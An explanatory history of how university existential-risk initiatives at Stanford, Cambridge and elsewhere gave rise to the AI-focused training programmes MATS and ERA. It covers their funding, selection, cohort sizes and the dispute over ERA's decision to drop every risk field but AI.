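# How university existential-risk initiatives became AI safety training programmes

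## What were the university existential-risk initiatives?

Between 2020 and 2022, students and academics at Stanford, Cambridge and Chicago and in Switzerland set up existential-risk initiatives, groups that drew young people into work on threats to humanity's survival. They held conferences, taught courses and ran reading groups, but their best-known activity was the summer fellowship, a paid programme of about two to three months in which a newcomer did a research project under a mentor. A single cohort might include people studying subjects as different as how neural networks generalise, outbreak detection in West Africa and nuclear deterrence. But by 2024 the two best-known training programmes to come out of the initiatives, MATS (from Stanford) and ERA (from Cambridge), worked only on artificial intelligence. Both added biosecurity in 2026.

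### The risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, which could happen even if some people survived. In 2022, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) told applicants that an incredibly successful project would slightly lower the chance of extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a permanent reduction in humanity's potential. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a separate research centre at Cambridge, names only extinction and civilisational collapse in its *About us*.

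Global catastrophic risk, the wider term, means a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not the harm threatens extinction. A pandemic that killed one person in twenty would be a global catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover from it. The initiatives did not distinguish strictly between the two terms. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, Founders Pledge's recommendation to donors, uses both for the same list of threats. This was convenient because it is easier to argue that a nuclear war or extreme warming would be a catastrophe than that either would cause human extinction. A group that used both terms could cover all four subjects without settling that argument.

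Those four subjects were AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk and extreme climate change. Organisers usually called these risk fields "cause areas". AI safety means technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Biosecurity covers dangerous outbreaks, especially ones that someone might engineer. SERI (2022), the Stanford initiative, offered places in all four fields, as well as for "field building" and miscellaneous projects. CERI had the same four streams and a fifth for projects that fitted none of them.

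Many of the organisers and applicants came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many EA members give great weight to people not yet born, so preventing extinction looks unusually valuable to them. EA student groups already brought together people who were choosing a career and wanted it to do good, and Stanford's organisers had found that students responded far better to talk of careers than of donations.

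The initiatives had close ties to effective altruism. According to Stanford EA's *Meet the Team*, Kuhan Jeyapragasan and other members of that student group founded SERI. The Swiss initiative was a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. SERI and CERI advertised on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, and SERI also recruited at the movement's conferences, both of which reach people who have already heard the argument for working on existential risk.

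The main funder was Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said then that it had helped the couple give over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### A family of similar names

The initiatives' names were easy to confuse. The Cambridge fellowship moved to a new organisation, ERA, at the end of 2022. ERA said it dropped the old name partly because people mixed up CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI, and it hoped to spend less time explaining which one it was.

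The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) opened on 15 May 2020, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. It was part of the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and its directors were Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, a senior research scholar. CERI was a Cambridge project, dating from April 2021, that students and full-time organisers ran together. It was separate from the similarly named CSER, whose researchers mentored some of its fellows. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI, after the country code CH) aimed to encourage students, researchers and professors to do "meaningful work" on global catastrophic risks, according to EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative*. LERI was the London group. The Chicago group called itself the Chicago School of Existential Risk and had a page on the website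 of the university's effective altruism group. It later became the Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, according to the funder's note in Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* (2025).

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) had a different role from these initiatives, despite its similar name. According to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Andrew Critch founded it in 2017 as a public charity that gives free services to university research groups. Universities can be slow and awkward about small purchases, so BERI bought equipment, software and food for its partners, gave them a travel account and hired experts for them. In an early grant proposal, BERI (2017) described its support as administrative, logistical, technical and "occasionally financial".

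In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to BERI to cover the stipends of SERI's fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2022) describes a further grant, made the next summer, as support for BERI's collaboration with SERI. Some of SERI's funding therefore appears under BERI's name in lists of grants.

### From application form to symposium

The 2022 Cambridge fellowship is a fair example of these programmes. CERI accepted applications from anyone until 3 April, but it aimed the fellowship at students and people early in their careers and particularly encouraged undergraduates to apply. More than 60 per cent of the fellows were undergraduates.

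Applicants to CERI first answered essay questions, which took around two hours. Two people, including the organiser in charge of the relevant risk field, marked each set of answers without knowing who had written it. The rest of the assessment was a short interview. CERI judged applicants on their ability to contribute to research and their motivation to reduce existential risk. The second criterion must have favoured people already persuaded by the argument for reducing it.

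Some applicants resented ERA's long application form. One commenter on ERA's announcement pointed out that about 650 people had competed for 24 places, that some had spent more than five hours on applications of this kind, and that unsuccessful applicants received no feedback. An organiser replied that the form was long on purpose, because the questions made people explore the field and organise their thoughts, and that several applicants had said they learnt something from them. Another commenter, who had spent hours reading research agendas to apply, said the time was well spent.

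After offers went out in the second half of April, the organisers developed a project idea for each fellow and found a mentor who suited the project and the kind of help the fellow needed. Mentors were researchers in a related field who gave weekly guidance. CERI offered them £40 an hour, according to its *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship*. From 4 July the fellows lived together in a Cambridge college and worked in an office in the city centre. They received £5,600 for the ten weeks, plus housing, food and travel, and the programme included talks and trips to Oxford and London.

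Three of the projects appear in CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022). Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney studied how companies that make DNA to order can screen for malicious orders, since a customer could use the DNA to rebuild a pathogen such as smallpox. They compared checking a sequence against a list of known dangers with using machine learning to predict what the sequence would do, and wrote a policy briefing. Peter Rautenbach studied how flaws in machine learning could raise the risk of nuclear war if states build it into their early-warning systems, where a false alarm might lead to a launch. Catherine Brewer studied how AI could change state surveillance over the next fifteen years. Rautenbach's project belongs as much to AI safety as to nuclear risk, so a count of projects by field depends partly on how the organisers classified such projects.

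The summer closed with a symposium on 5 September. CERI grouped the talks by risk field. The climate projects included work on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth and on outbreaks of insects or other pests that could damage the world's food supply. CERI held back some recordings, in some cases because they contained "infohazards", information that could help someone do harm.

SERI, CHERI and CERI were the three largest initiatives, and all three ran a fellowship that summer. Their organisers supplied these figures for a joint survey of fellows:

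| 2022 programme | SERI | CHERI | CERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 325 | about 80 | about 650 |
| Places | 33 | 21 | 24 |
| Applications per place | about 10 | about 4 | about 27 |
| Length | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Stipend | $7,500 | CHF 6,000 (about $6,000) | £5,600 (about $7,060) |
| In person or remote | mixed | partly in person: at least one week and one weekend | in person |

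The organisers gave two different breakdowns of SERI's 33 places. One lists 12 fellows in person and 21 remote. The other lists 11 in person and 17 remote, which is five short of the total. Some of the entries date from plans at the start of the summer, which may explain the gap. SERI offered remote places partly because of visas. It held its programme in Berkeley and could not help foreigners enter the US, so international applicants could only take part remotely.

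The difference in applications per place reflects selection aims as well as popularity. CHERI's organisers chose some fellows because they knew little about existential risk. They reasoned that a committed applicant would probably find a similar opportunity elsewhere, while a newcomer might change direction because of the summer programme. They wanted a counterfactual effect, meaning a change that would not have happened without the programme. A programme that accepts one applicant in 27, and scores them partly on motivation, may select abler fellows but change their careers less.

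### What the organisers expected to achieve

CERI wrote that it cared more about training its fellows for later careers than about the direct impact of their summer work. Founders Pledge used the phrase "talent pipeline" to describe SERI, meaning the steps by which people enter a field, from first contact through training and a first job to a senior role. The funder's aim was broader. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* lists the grant for CERI's summer programme under outreach to enlarge the community of people "motivated to improve the long-term future".

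The fullest statement came from ERA, the non-profit that took over the Cambridge fellowship. In 2023, when the programme still covered existential risk in general, its staff published a theory of change, an account of how a programme's activities should lead to its intended result. ERA would recruit promising people, improve their research skills, introduce them to experts and give them realistic experience of the work. The staff expected that some would then choose careers they would not otherwise have chosen, the field would gain researchers, and existential risk would fall a little. They wanted people who could build their own research agendas, so each fellow proposed a topic and developed it with a research manager before working out a plan with a mentor. The applicants' interests therefore considerably influenced which risks the programme worked on.

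ERA's staff also listed eight assumptions behind the plan and rated their confidence in each. They had high confidence that there was demand for the fellowship, that ERA had the resources to run it, that fellows were willing to learn, and that contacts made over the summer would turn into collaborations. They had moderate confidence that the projects suited the fellows, that trying research helps people judge whether it suits them, and that established researchers would make time for beginners. They had low confidence only in the assumption that fellows would stay in existential-risk research afterwards.

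The rest depends on that assumption. The staff estimated that about 80 per cent of earlier fellows were still doing relevant work and about 60 per cent were doing research directly, but they based these figures on personal contacts and quick web searches, and most of those fellows were still studying for degrees. Even firm figures would not establish how many would have taken the same path without the fellowship.

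The evidence for demand was also mixed. Funders and other organisers had told ERA that the field was short of people, and more than 600 people had applied for the 2023 programme. The applications showed that people wanted a fellowship, but not that anyone would hire them afterwards. Such a large number of applicants also seems inconsistent with a shortage of talent, unless the field was short of trained people.

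ERA's staff also counted two different outcomes as successes. A fellow might go on to research existential risk, or might learn over the summer that the work did not suit them and leave for something else useful. The staff asked readers how anyone would recognise a failure if both count. Founders Pledge had raised a related problem about SERI. An undergraduate who takes up the subject may need many years to reach a position of influence, and the fellowship will be only one of the things that led there. The charity still recommended SERI, drawing on Open Philanthropy's research, and disclosed that it had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy.

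The theory also did not depend on which risk a fellow worked on. A fellow who went into AI safety and one who went into nuclear policy each added one researcher to the total, so ERA could have changed its mix of fields entirely and still met its stated objectives. In 2023 its staff did ask whether the fellowship should train generalists or specialists, and what kind of specialist training would make sense for existential risk.

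## How did MATS grow out of Stanford's initiative?

SERI began with a class. In the summer of 2017 Stephen Luby, later one of SERI's two directors, wrote to Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask if Edwards wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards accepted within half an hour, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). Luby was an epidemiologist who had grown up in Omaha beside an air command base, a likely target for Soviet missiles. Edwards, who also came from outside AI research, had worked on climate change for thirty years and, before that, on the role of computers in nuclear war.

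They first taught the course in spring 2019, and about 100 students took it the following year. For that second class, Edwards and Luby scheduled two lectures a week over Zoom and two discussion sections (*Preventing Human Extinction*, 2020). The course covered climate change and environmental damage, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, and misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Each student researched one threat. One chose a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and another misaligned AI.

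The 2020 class met in the first months of COVID-19, but its teachers did not count the virus as a global catastrophic risk. Luby had in mind disasters from which humanity could not recover, such as one that destroyed all scientific knowledge and left most people illiterate, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

The demand for the course surprised Luby. Open Philanthropy got in touch, as did someone from the effective altruism movement. Luby thought it might have been Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who led Stanford's effective altruism student group. Their conversations led to SERI, which launched that May and focused on the same four risks as the class. About 20 undergraduates belonged to it, including former students of the course and members of the effective altruism group.

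### The first summer projects

SERI began with a remote summer research programme, which ran for ten weeks from 22 June 2020. Open Philanthropy funded 10 to 20 undergraduate projects, with a stipend of $7,500 each. Jeyapragasan, who helped to design the programme, said it received scores of detailed applications and would have needed millions of dollars to fund them all. Climate change was the most popular subject, and other applications covered nuclear policy or bioengineering. The Stanford Daily did not mention AI in its account of the applications.

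The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program* told later applicants to concentrate on worst cases. A study of the worst that could follow from solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it) was within SERI's scope, but a study of how climate change affects health in California was not. This rule applied to all four fields, but it probably excluded more climate proposals than AI proposals, because most climate research deals with harm well short of the collapse of civilisation.

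The following summer's programme was varied. SERI's archive page for it, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship*, features nine projects, which divide as follows:

| Field | Featured projects, 2021 | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3 | inferring the goals of several interacting agents from their behaviour; learning to give advice from users' feedback; how China makes AI policy |
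| Biosecurity | 2 | an outbreak of bird flu that spreads between people; the safety of engineered communities of microbes |
| Nuclear | 1 | nationalism, media and public opinion in India |
| Climate and environment | 1 | managing ecosystems that have no precedent |
| More than one field | 2 | diets after a catastrophe that blocks out sunlight; treaties that enforce themselves and so reduce the danger of technology races |

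The treaty project could also be counted as AI, which would bring that field to four of the nine. SERI chose which projects to feature, so the table may not represent the whole cohort. Still, AI had a substantial share alongside other fields before MATS existed. SERI's reading groups were similarly varied. One introduced AI safety, and another, which SERI ran with Cambridge, covered biosecurity, according to Founders Pledge.

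### A trial with one mentor

In the autumn of 2021 SERI started a second programme with a much narrower subject. It was called the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, or MATS. "ML" stands for machine learning, and "alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The organisers used "theory" to mean reasoning about the problem from first principles rather than running experiments.

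The trial lasted six weeks, and the researcher Evan Hubinger mentored everyone in it. According to *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021), the organisers interviewed promising participants suggested by teachers of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a Cambridge reading course on AI safety, and did not advertise for applicants. SERI paid the chosen participants to work ten hours a week.

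The scholars worked through Hubinger's reading list. Each then wrote a post explaining and extending an existing piece of alignment research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for the field). The organisers expected to publish 10 to 15 of these posts in December. Hubinger would use them to decide who continued to a two-month programme of original research on problems from his list.

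MATS aimed to fill the gap between finishing an AI safety reading group and working in the field. SERI's summer fellowship also gave newcomers their first experience of research, but MATS took people who had already chosen and studied AI. The trial therefore had little to do with persuading students of existential risk to choose AI over other subjects, and its recruits did not come through SERI's own class or fellowship.

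### From one mentor to seventeen

MATS grew quickly, and for the summer of 2022 it accepted open applications and offered six mentors. Scholars spent four weeks reading part-time at home and two weeks on a trial research project with a mentor. Those who did well then spent eight weeks in Berkeley, where many alignment researchers already worked. MATS provided housing and an office there. The full programme paid $22,000, about three times the stipend of SERI's general fellowship that summer, and covered expenses.

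One commenter on the call for applications worried that the two-week trial would discourage cautious students, who might give up other summer plans and then fail to get a place in Berkeley. The commenter suggested letting scholars try out two or three mentors, as some doctoral programmes do, so that one poor match would not end their participation. MATS kept its stages, but by the following spring it was telling applicants that they would normally continue from training to research.

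The call for the winter 2022–23 cohort named 17 mentors, including Andrew Critch, BERI's founder. That cohort had 57 scholars, according to an organiser's comment on *SERI MATS*, the call for the next cohort. A little over a year after its trial, MATS was as large as SERI's and CERI's general summer fellowships combined, which had offered 57 places in 2022.

MATS first used London as a place for scholars to continue work they had begun in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy paid Conjecture, an AI safety company, to provide an office there for scholars who wanted more time on their projects, and later supported a London extension for the third cohort. By October 2023 the extension lasted four months and took place in London by default.

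### Leaving SERI

MATS stopped using Stanford's name between April and October 2023. *SERI MATS*, which opened applications on 8 April, still described the programme as a joint initiative of SERI and BERI. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, which opened applications on 20 October, called it "MATS (previously SERI MATS)". A Good Ventures grant record from November 2023 lists money for BERI's work on MATS with AI Safety Support, another non-profit, and does not mention SERI. At about this time the programme, by then only partly about theory, also added an ampersand to its name, which became "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars".

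MATS left BERI a few months later. BERI was its fiscal sponsor until 2024, so MATS operated under BERI's charitable status and did not need its own. MATS then became an independent charity, according to its *Financial Transparency*, and it now also has a British subsidiary.

The organisers did not explain in either call why they had dropped SERI's name. But SERI provided little that would have been hard for MATS to replace. In 2022 the organisers told applicants that SERI could not fund them, and the stipends came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. BERI handled the money. The mentors came from AI companies, non-profits and other universities, and the scholars lived and worked in Berkeley, about 40 miles from Stanford.

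MATS dealt only with AI from its first day. SERI added it to a general programme covering four risk fields and ran both for a time before MATS left. MATS was therefore not a narrowed and renamed SERI, as its old name might suggest. In the summer of 2022, while MATS's second cohort was under way, SERI's general fellowship still covered all four fields. Open Philanthropy also categorised them separately, putting its grant for SERI's student education under global catastrophic risks and its first grant for MATS under risks from advanced AI.

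Nobody had to close a biosecurity or climate stream to make room for MATS as it grew. The student organisers had limited time, though, so looking for alignment mentors left them fewer hours to look for nuclear ones.

The two founders of MATS both moved to AI safety from physics, and neither left a career in another risk field to do so. Ryan Kidd took a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland and did independent alignment research for SERI before becoming chief executive of MATS. Christian Smith, the chief operating officer, studied particle physics and teaching at Stanford and did research at CERN. According to MATS, they also co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI.

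### How a cohort works

The fourth cohort, in the summer of 2023, was the first to finish after the change of name had begun, and its organisers wrote an unusually detailed account of it. They first chose mentors, considering how much each person's research might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, how much mentoring experience they had, and what they would do without MATS's support. The organisers wanted a range of approaches to AI risk in case some failed, whereas SERI had spread its fellows over several different risks.

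Candidates then applied to particular mentors, most of whom set difficult questions or tasks. Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported that 461 people applied and 69, or about 15 per cent, got in. Acceptance rates ranged from zero to 31 per cent between mentors. MATS accepted that the demanding application would deter some good people. Its organisers believed that a few exceptional scholars would account for most of the programme's benefit, and that mentors' time was scarcer than applicants.

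The cohort then passed through three phases:

1. **Training.** For four weeks the scholars studied remotely. MATS provided a general course on alignment, but about a quarter of them attended none of its discussion groups, probably because many mentors had set their own reading.
2. **Research.** Sixty scholars continued to the main phase of about two months, 50 of them in Berkeley and ten remotely. They worked with 15 mentors. Halfway through, each scholar had to submit a plan that explained which danger from AI the project addressed and how the work would reduce it. The phase closed with a day of ten-minute talks.
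3. **Extension.** Of the 33 scholars who applied for more time, 25 got it. MATS considered the mentor's opinion, the grade for the research plan and whether the scholar had found outside funding.

Most scholars moved from training to research without trouble, but some mentors used training as a second stage of selection. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, kept nine of the 19 scholars who completed his training in one round, according to *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*.

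This arrangement gave applicants much less influence over the subject than they had in Cambridge, where fellows proposed their own topics. About a quarter of MATS scholars in 2023 said they had complete control over their research direction, but only within their mentor's field. Somebody who wanted to study nuclear deterrence had no mentor to apply to. Changes in young people's interests could affect how many applied to MATS, but the programme could not have moved into another risk field unless the organisers recruited different mentors.

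The scholars were also further into their careers than the fellows at the general initiatives. Most of CERI's 2022 fellows were undergraduates, whereas 88 per cent of the 2023 MATS scholars already had a degree and almost a quarter had a doctorate or were studying for one. Rocket and colleagues asked the scholars what they would have done that summer without MATS, and let them choose several answers. Half said independent research, 46 per cent said studying on their own and 41 per cent said a job at a technology company. These answers are some evidence that MATS mainly supported people who were already heading into AI. They reveal little about whether it drew anyone away from biosecurity or nuclear policy, because the organisers did not report those as alternatives.

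By 2026 MATS was a much larger organisation. It had supported 446 researchers by early that year, according to Kidd, and had offices in Berkeley and London. In the summer of 2023, five coaches helped scholars with their research and careers; the staff page now lists more than 25 research managers. The cohort that began on 28 September 2026 was the first to run in autumn, part of a move to three cohorts a year. Its main phase lasted ten weeks.

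MATS now selects applicants more centrally. They apply first to broad tracks, then to groups of mentors within them. MATS reviews the applications before individual mentors add their own tests and interviews. The tracks in 2026 included experiments, theory, forecasting, policy, computer security, founding new organisations and, for the first time, biosecurity.

### SERI after MATS

SERI carried on with all four risks. It held a conference or symposium every year from 2023 to 2026 and became particularly interested in cascading risks, where one disaster sets off another or makes it worse. One author at the 2023 conference, for example, examined how a nuclear winter would affect a planet already under severe environmental strain. The proceedings of that conference, *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, contain 19 papers besides the introduction and conclusion, and only two have AI in their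 titles. SERI published the collection while AI safety was growing fastest among the programmes that had started alongside it.

AI was more prominent at the 2026 symposium but did not dominate it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened with a half-hour talk on emerging technologies. The timetable in CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* then lists two sessions on AI, totalling 90 minutes, and two on weapons of mass destruction and strategic risks, also totalling 90. Biodefence had 75 minutes. Energy and the environment had only 30, though that field had attracted the most applications in 2020. Luby, who had started the class with Edwards, spoke at the close.

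The summer fellowship also continued, but with narrower eligibility. In 2022 people from other universities and countries could apply. In 2025 the fellowship was "currently only open to Stanford students", according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*. The same restriction applied in 2026, when fellows had to work on campus full-time for a stipend of $8,000. Stanford students still wanted the places. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* showed 164 active applications, about half as many as in 2022, even though far fewer people were eligible.

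SERI's public events remained open to outsiders. The 2025 symposium was free for the first 180 people to attend and had a live stream, according to *Register for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*. Ten of the 18 speakers on the 2026 timetable came from outside Stanford, though mostly from institutions nearby, and the organisers again offered online registration. SERI's reach shrank in training, where it had once paid and supervised people from elsewhere for a whole summer, but there is no sign that its public events reached fewer outsiders. A day of talks does much less to bring someone into a field than ten weeks of research with a mentor.

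SERI gave no reason for the restriction in its 2025 or 2026 notice, and nothing directly connects it to the departure of MATS. Together, though, the two changes left students outside Stanford with fewer options. In 2022 a student in another country could apply to SERI to spend the summer on nuclear risk, or to MATS to spend it on AI. By 2025 that student could apply only to MATS, to work on AI.

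## Why did the Cambridge fellowship drop every risk but AI?

Unlike MATS, which never covered other risks, the Cambridge fellowship accepted projects on any existential risk for three summers before accepting only AI projects in 2024. Two of its former research managers publicly challenged the decision and ERA defended it, so the reasoning is unusually easy to examine.

### From student project to separate organisation

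Nandini Shiralkar founded CERI in April 2021 while studying engineering at Trinity College, Cambridge, and the first fellowship took place that summer. Related projects soon followed, such as an introductory course on existential risk that students ran on their own. In September 2022, after the second fellowship, CERI announced that it was evaluating its impact and long-term strategy, but did not promise a third fellowship.

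That December, Shiralkar announced that the fellowship would move to the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) and that CERI would become a student group working within Cambridge. ERA operated under the charitable status of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The student group continued after the split, and Good Ventures lists a grant for its expenses from a year later.

At that point, ERA gave no hint that it would narrow its subject. It was looking for people to lead work in its main fields, and gave AI safety and biosecurity as examples. When a commenter regretted that the new name lacked Cambridge's prestige, ERA replied that the name would let it run similar programmes elsewhere. Still, the split probably made the later change easier, because a small staff now controlled the fellowship and no longer shared an organisation with students who ran courses on all the risks.

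### The mixed cohort of 2023

In 2023 ERA kept CERI's subjects, divided into six streams: technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change, and "misc & meta", which included projects on existential risk as a whole. Each stream had a research manager, who interviewed applicants and later met the fellows every week.

According to ERA's *Hiring Retrospective*, the staff planned for about 20 fellows, three or four in each stream, but accepted 31 because the applications were better than expected. They let some fellows work remotely, and about 24 spent the eight weeks in Cambridge. Trinity College's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* mentions projects on climate tipping points, new designs for AI systems and catastrophic biological risk. One fellow was writing a doctorate on US nuclear strategy.

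Within each stream, the managers ranked candidates by a weighted average of the written application and the interview, in a ratio of five to three. Scores from different streams were not comparable, so the staff used their own judgement to decide how many places each field should have. Some fellows who had applied to several streams were accepted by the one where they had the most experience rather than the one that interested them most, so a fellow's stream did not always match their career plans.

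The fellowship opened with two days of talks for all the fellows. Researchers from CSER gave most of them, on the history and ethics of the field, on governance, and on methods for thinking about disasters that have never happened. Fellows also got practical advice, such as how to review the literature. The programme started with basic concepts because some fellows had never dealt explicitly with existential risk. Newcomers seem to have gained the most. A few of the more experienced fellows found the two days less useful, though some people changed their research questions because of the talks.

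ERA wanted the fellows to argue. It invited speakers who disagreed about central questions, including some critics of effective altruism, and told the fellows in a message that it had no official view on most of the issues.

The eight weeks included 34 events with speakers. Nine were on existential risk in general, seven on AI, three each on biosecurity and climate, two on nuclear weapons and one on AI and biosecurity together. Others covered careers, forecasting and writing. Paul Edwards, the co-director of SERI, asked whether climate change was ungovernable. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy head of NATO, spoke about difficult negotiations. ERA reported that nearly every event drew people from several streams.

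The reading groups also brought together fellows from different fields. An outside facilitator led one on existential risk in general, and smaller groups covered AI and nuclear risk. ERA encouraged fellows to form their own groups by paying for dinner on the evenings they met. Fellows from other streams joined these groups, and the climate and "meta" fellows held a joint discussion.

### What the fellows thought of it

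ERA surveyed the fellows and published the results. On average, they rated the knowledge they had gained 8.4 out of 10, the events 7.7 and their gains in research skills 7.1. Most complaints about the events concerned short notice. One fellow gave the events 9 and their organisation 2.

These scores measure satisfaction. ERA did not test what the fellows knew before and after, and people who enjoyed a summer among friends may rate everything about it generously. There was also no comparison group, so a score of 8.4 does not show how much the fellows would have learnt from two months of reading at home. ERA also cautioned that people tend to remember the first and last parts of an experience best, which may have raised the opening workshop's score.

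The gap between the knowledge and skills scores is more informative than either score alone, because the same people rated both on the same scale and generous rating would have raised both scores. ERA explained the gap, plausibly, by saying that its events had taught fellows more about existential risk in general than about their own fields, and had helped broad projects more than narrow ones. Many fellows wanted training in the methods their projects needed. ERA had tried to provide it but thought it had largely failed, because a project on the theory of AI agents and one on treaties for extreme risks need very different skills.

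This is a reasonable argument for specialising, and a better one than some that ERA offered the following year. But dropping the other risks only partly solves the problem. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists the 28 people in the first AI-only cohort. One studied ways to steer a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, and another worked out the best level of punitive damages under compulsory insurance. Both worked on AI risk, but they used hardly any of the same methods. The second could probably have shared more training with someone studying climate treaties.

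The review also contains evidence for mixing fields. Many fellows rated their contact with one another as the most important part of the summer. Staff were highly confident that the reading groups had got people talking to colleagues in other fields, but only weakly confident that giving every field its own events had put the fields on an equal footing. None of this shows that the mix of fields itself helped fellows, since 24 AI researchers sharing an office might have valued one another's company just as much.

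### The announcement

After that summer, ERA decided to narrow the fellowship to AI. In a comment below the *Hiring Retrospective*, an organiser wrote that the fellowship would quite likely run again but that it was not yet clear who would run it or how it would be structured. By March 2024 ERA was advertising the "Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship", to run from 1 July to 23 August, and listing "Existential Risk Alliance" as its former name.

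ERA explained in a note at the end of the call that it wanted to direct its resources and attention towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology". It suggested that people who wanted to work on other risks try the summer fellowship in Chicago, and a commenter added that the Swiss initiative was probably running one too.

Moritz von Knebel asked why ERA was now prioritising AI to the exclusion of everything else, when AI had also been an increasingly capable emerging technology in 2023. He had been ERA's associate director and had managed the AI governance stream in 2023, so his own subject was not one of those dropped. The other critic, Gideon Futerman, had managed the climate stream. Both had been CERI fellows in 2022, von Knebel with a project on how governments can take account of future generations and Futerman with one on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

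ERA gave three main reasons: Cambridge was a good place for AI work, its AI alumni had done well, and beginners could achieve more in AI than in older fields. It did not mention money, though Open Philanthropy funded both the AI-only fellowship and the earlier one that covered several risks.

### Was Cambridge especially suited to AI?

ERA wrote that Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers and that the fellowship was working closely with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Krueger AI Safety Lab in the engineering department, and the AI specialists at CSER. ERA's office building also housed the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and some independent projects. All this made it easier to find mentors and research managers, and ERA called it a comparative advantage.

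Von Knebel found this odd, because the Leverhulme Centre and the office had been there for years. If good partners nearby were a reason to choose a subject, CSER's presence would be a reason to cover a broader set of risks. Futerman similarly said that Cambridge had always been a place where people from different risk fields worked together, largely through CSER, and that London probably had more people in AI governance. Futerman added that most of the events ERA's location had helped it organise in 2023 were not about AI, and that people from all the streams had attended them.

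About a quarter of the sessions on the event list dealt with AI, which supports Futerman on that last point. CSER's mentoring in 2022 ranged from DNA screening to nuclear command, and this supports the broader point about Cambridge.

The critics had the stronger argument. Comparative advantage depends on what an organisation would give up as well as on what it does well. ERA showed that an AI fellowship could flourish in Cambridge, which nobody had denied, but not that a mixed fellowship would do worse there or that Cambridge was a better place for AI than London. It also didn't name anything about Cambridge that had changed since the previous summer. Convenience may have mattered more than ERA's reply suggests. Six streams for 31 fellows meant six managers and six sets of contacts, and an organisation of ERA's size could save a lot of work by finding mentors in one field.

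### Had the AI fellows done better?

ERA called the success of its alumni, particularly those from the AI streams, a "more crucial factor" than its location. As evidence, it cited the six alumni stories it had published the previous October, four of which were about people who had continued with AI safety projects after the fellowship.

That evidence is very weak. ERA published the stories to help applicants see where the fellowship might lead, and wrote at the time that they were neither a representative sample nor intended as proof of impact. Its staff had picked six people out of more than 60, so the count of four out of six reflects whom they chose to feature and is a poor guide to how the alumni as a whole had fared.

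The stories don't show that the AI alumni did clearly better, either. Of the four, one had a one-year research assistant post, one was about to start the final year of a degree, one was looking for work with the UN or the US government, and one was writing up a study of protests and was unsure about staying in the field. Sarah Weiler, who had worked on nuclear risk in 2022, had done at least as well by most ordinary standards. She was by then a data scientist at the European Commission's research centre, studying the risk of conflict within countries, and two organisations had approached her about a joint project on nuclear risk because of the fellowship.

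Von Knebel gave several reasons why even a full count might mislead. As von Knebel remembered it, the AI fellows had been considerably more senior on average, and some had years of work experience. There were also many more of them, so they would produce more success stories even if they did no better individually. More jobs had opened in AI over the previous year than in nuclear or climate risk. And ERA's measure of success, taking part in AI safety projects, was open to dispute. Von Knebel was proud of what the AI governance fellows had gone on to do, and thought that helping some of them find jobs might have been the most useful part of working at ERA. But von Knebel objected to using their success as a reason for dropping the other streams.

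Futerman added that the programme had only ever had seven climate fellows, five of them in the summer of 2023, and that only three had been free to take a job for more than three months since their fellowship. This fits CERI's list of talks for 2022, which includes two climate fellows, one of them Futerman. Three people who had been looking for work for a few months were too few, over too short a time, to support a conclusion about a whole field.

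Futerman claimed that 75 per cent of the 2022 fellows from one non-AI field already had jobs, or offers of doctoral places, in projects on existential risk from AI. That was about as good as the record of the 2022 AI fellows. Futerman did not name the field, but it was probably nuclear risk, which had four fellows on CERI's list, so 75 per cent would mean three people. None of the other non-AI streams, with six fellows in biosecurity, two in climate and three in the miscellaneous stream, could give a share of exactly 75 per cent.

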